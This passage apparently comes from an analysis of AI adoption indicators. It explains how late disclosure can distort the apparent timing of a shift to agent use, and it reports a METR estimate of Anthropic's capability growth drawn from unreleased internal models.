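Late disclosure can also make a shift look rapid, and it can reverse the apparent order of the indicators. Suppose a developer's staff pass the halfway mark in January, but the company doesn't publish this until October. Customers get a new default in August, and someone files the first lawsuit in September. Internal use led the default by seven months, but an analyst who relied on publication dates would see the default first, then the lawsuit, then internal use, all within about two months. The analyst would conclude that the ranking was wrong and that the shift was much faster than it was.

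Developers have important internal models that outsiders know little about. In its November report on Anthropic, METR described three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With data from these models, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, before METR added the newer models.

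This does not show that Anthropic's staff have stopped supervising agents. Researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.
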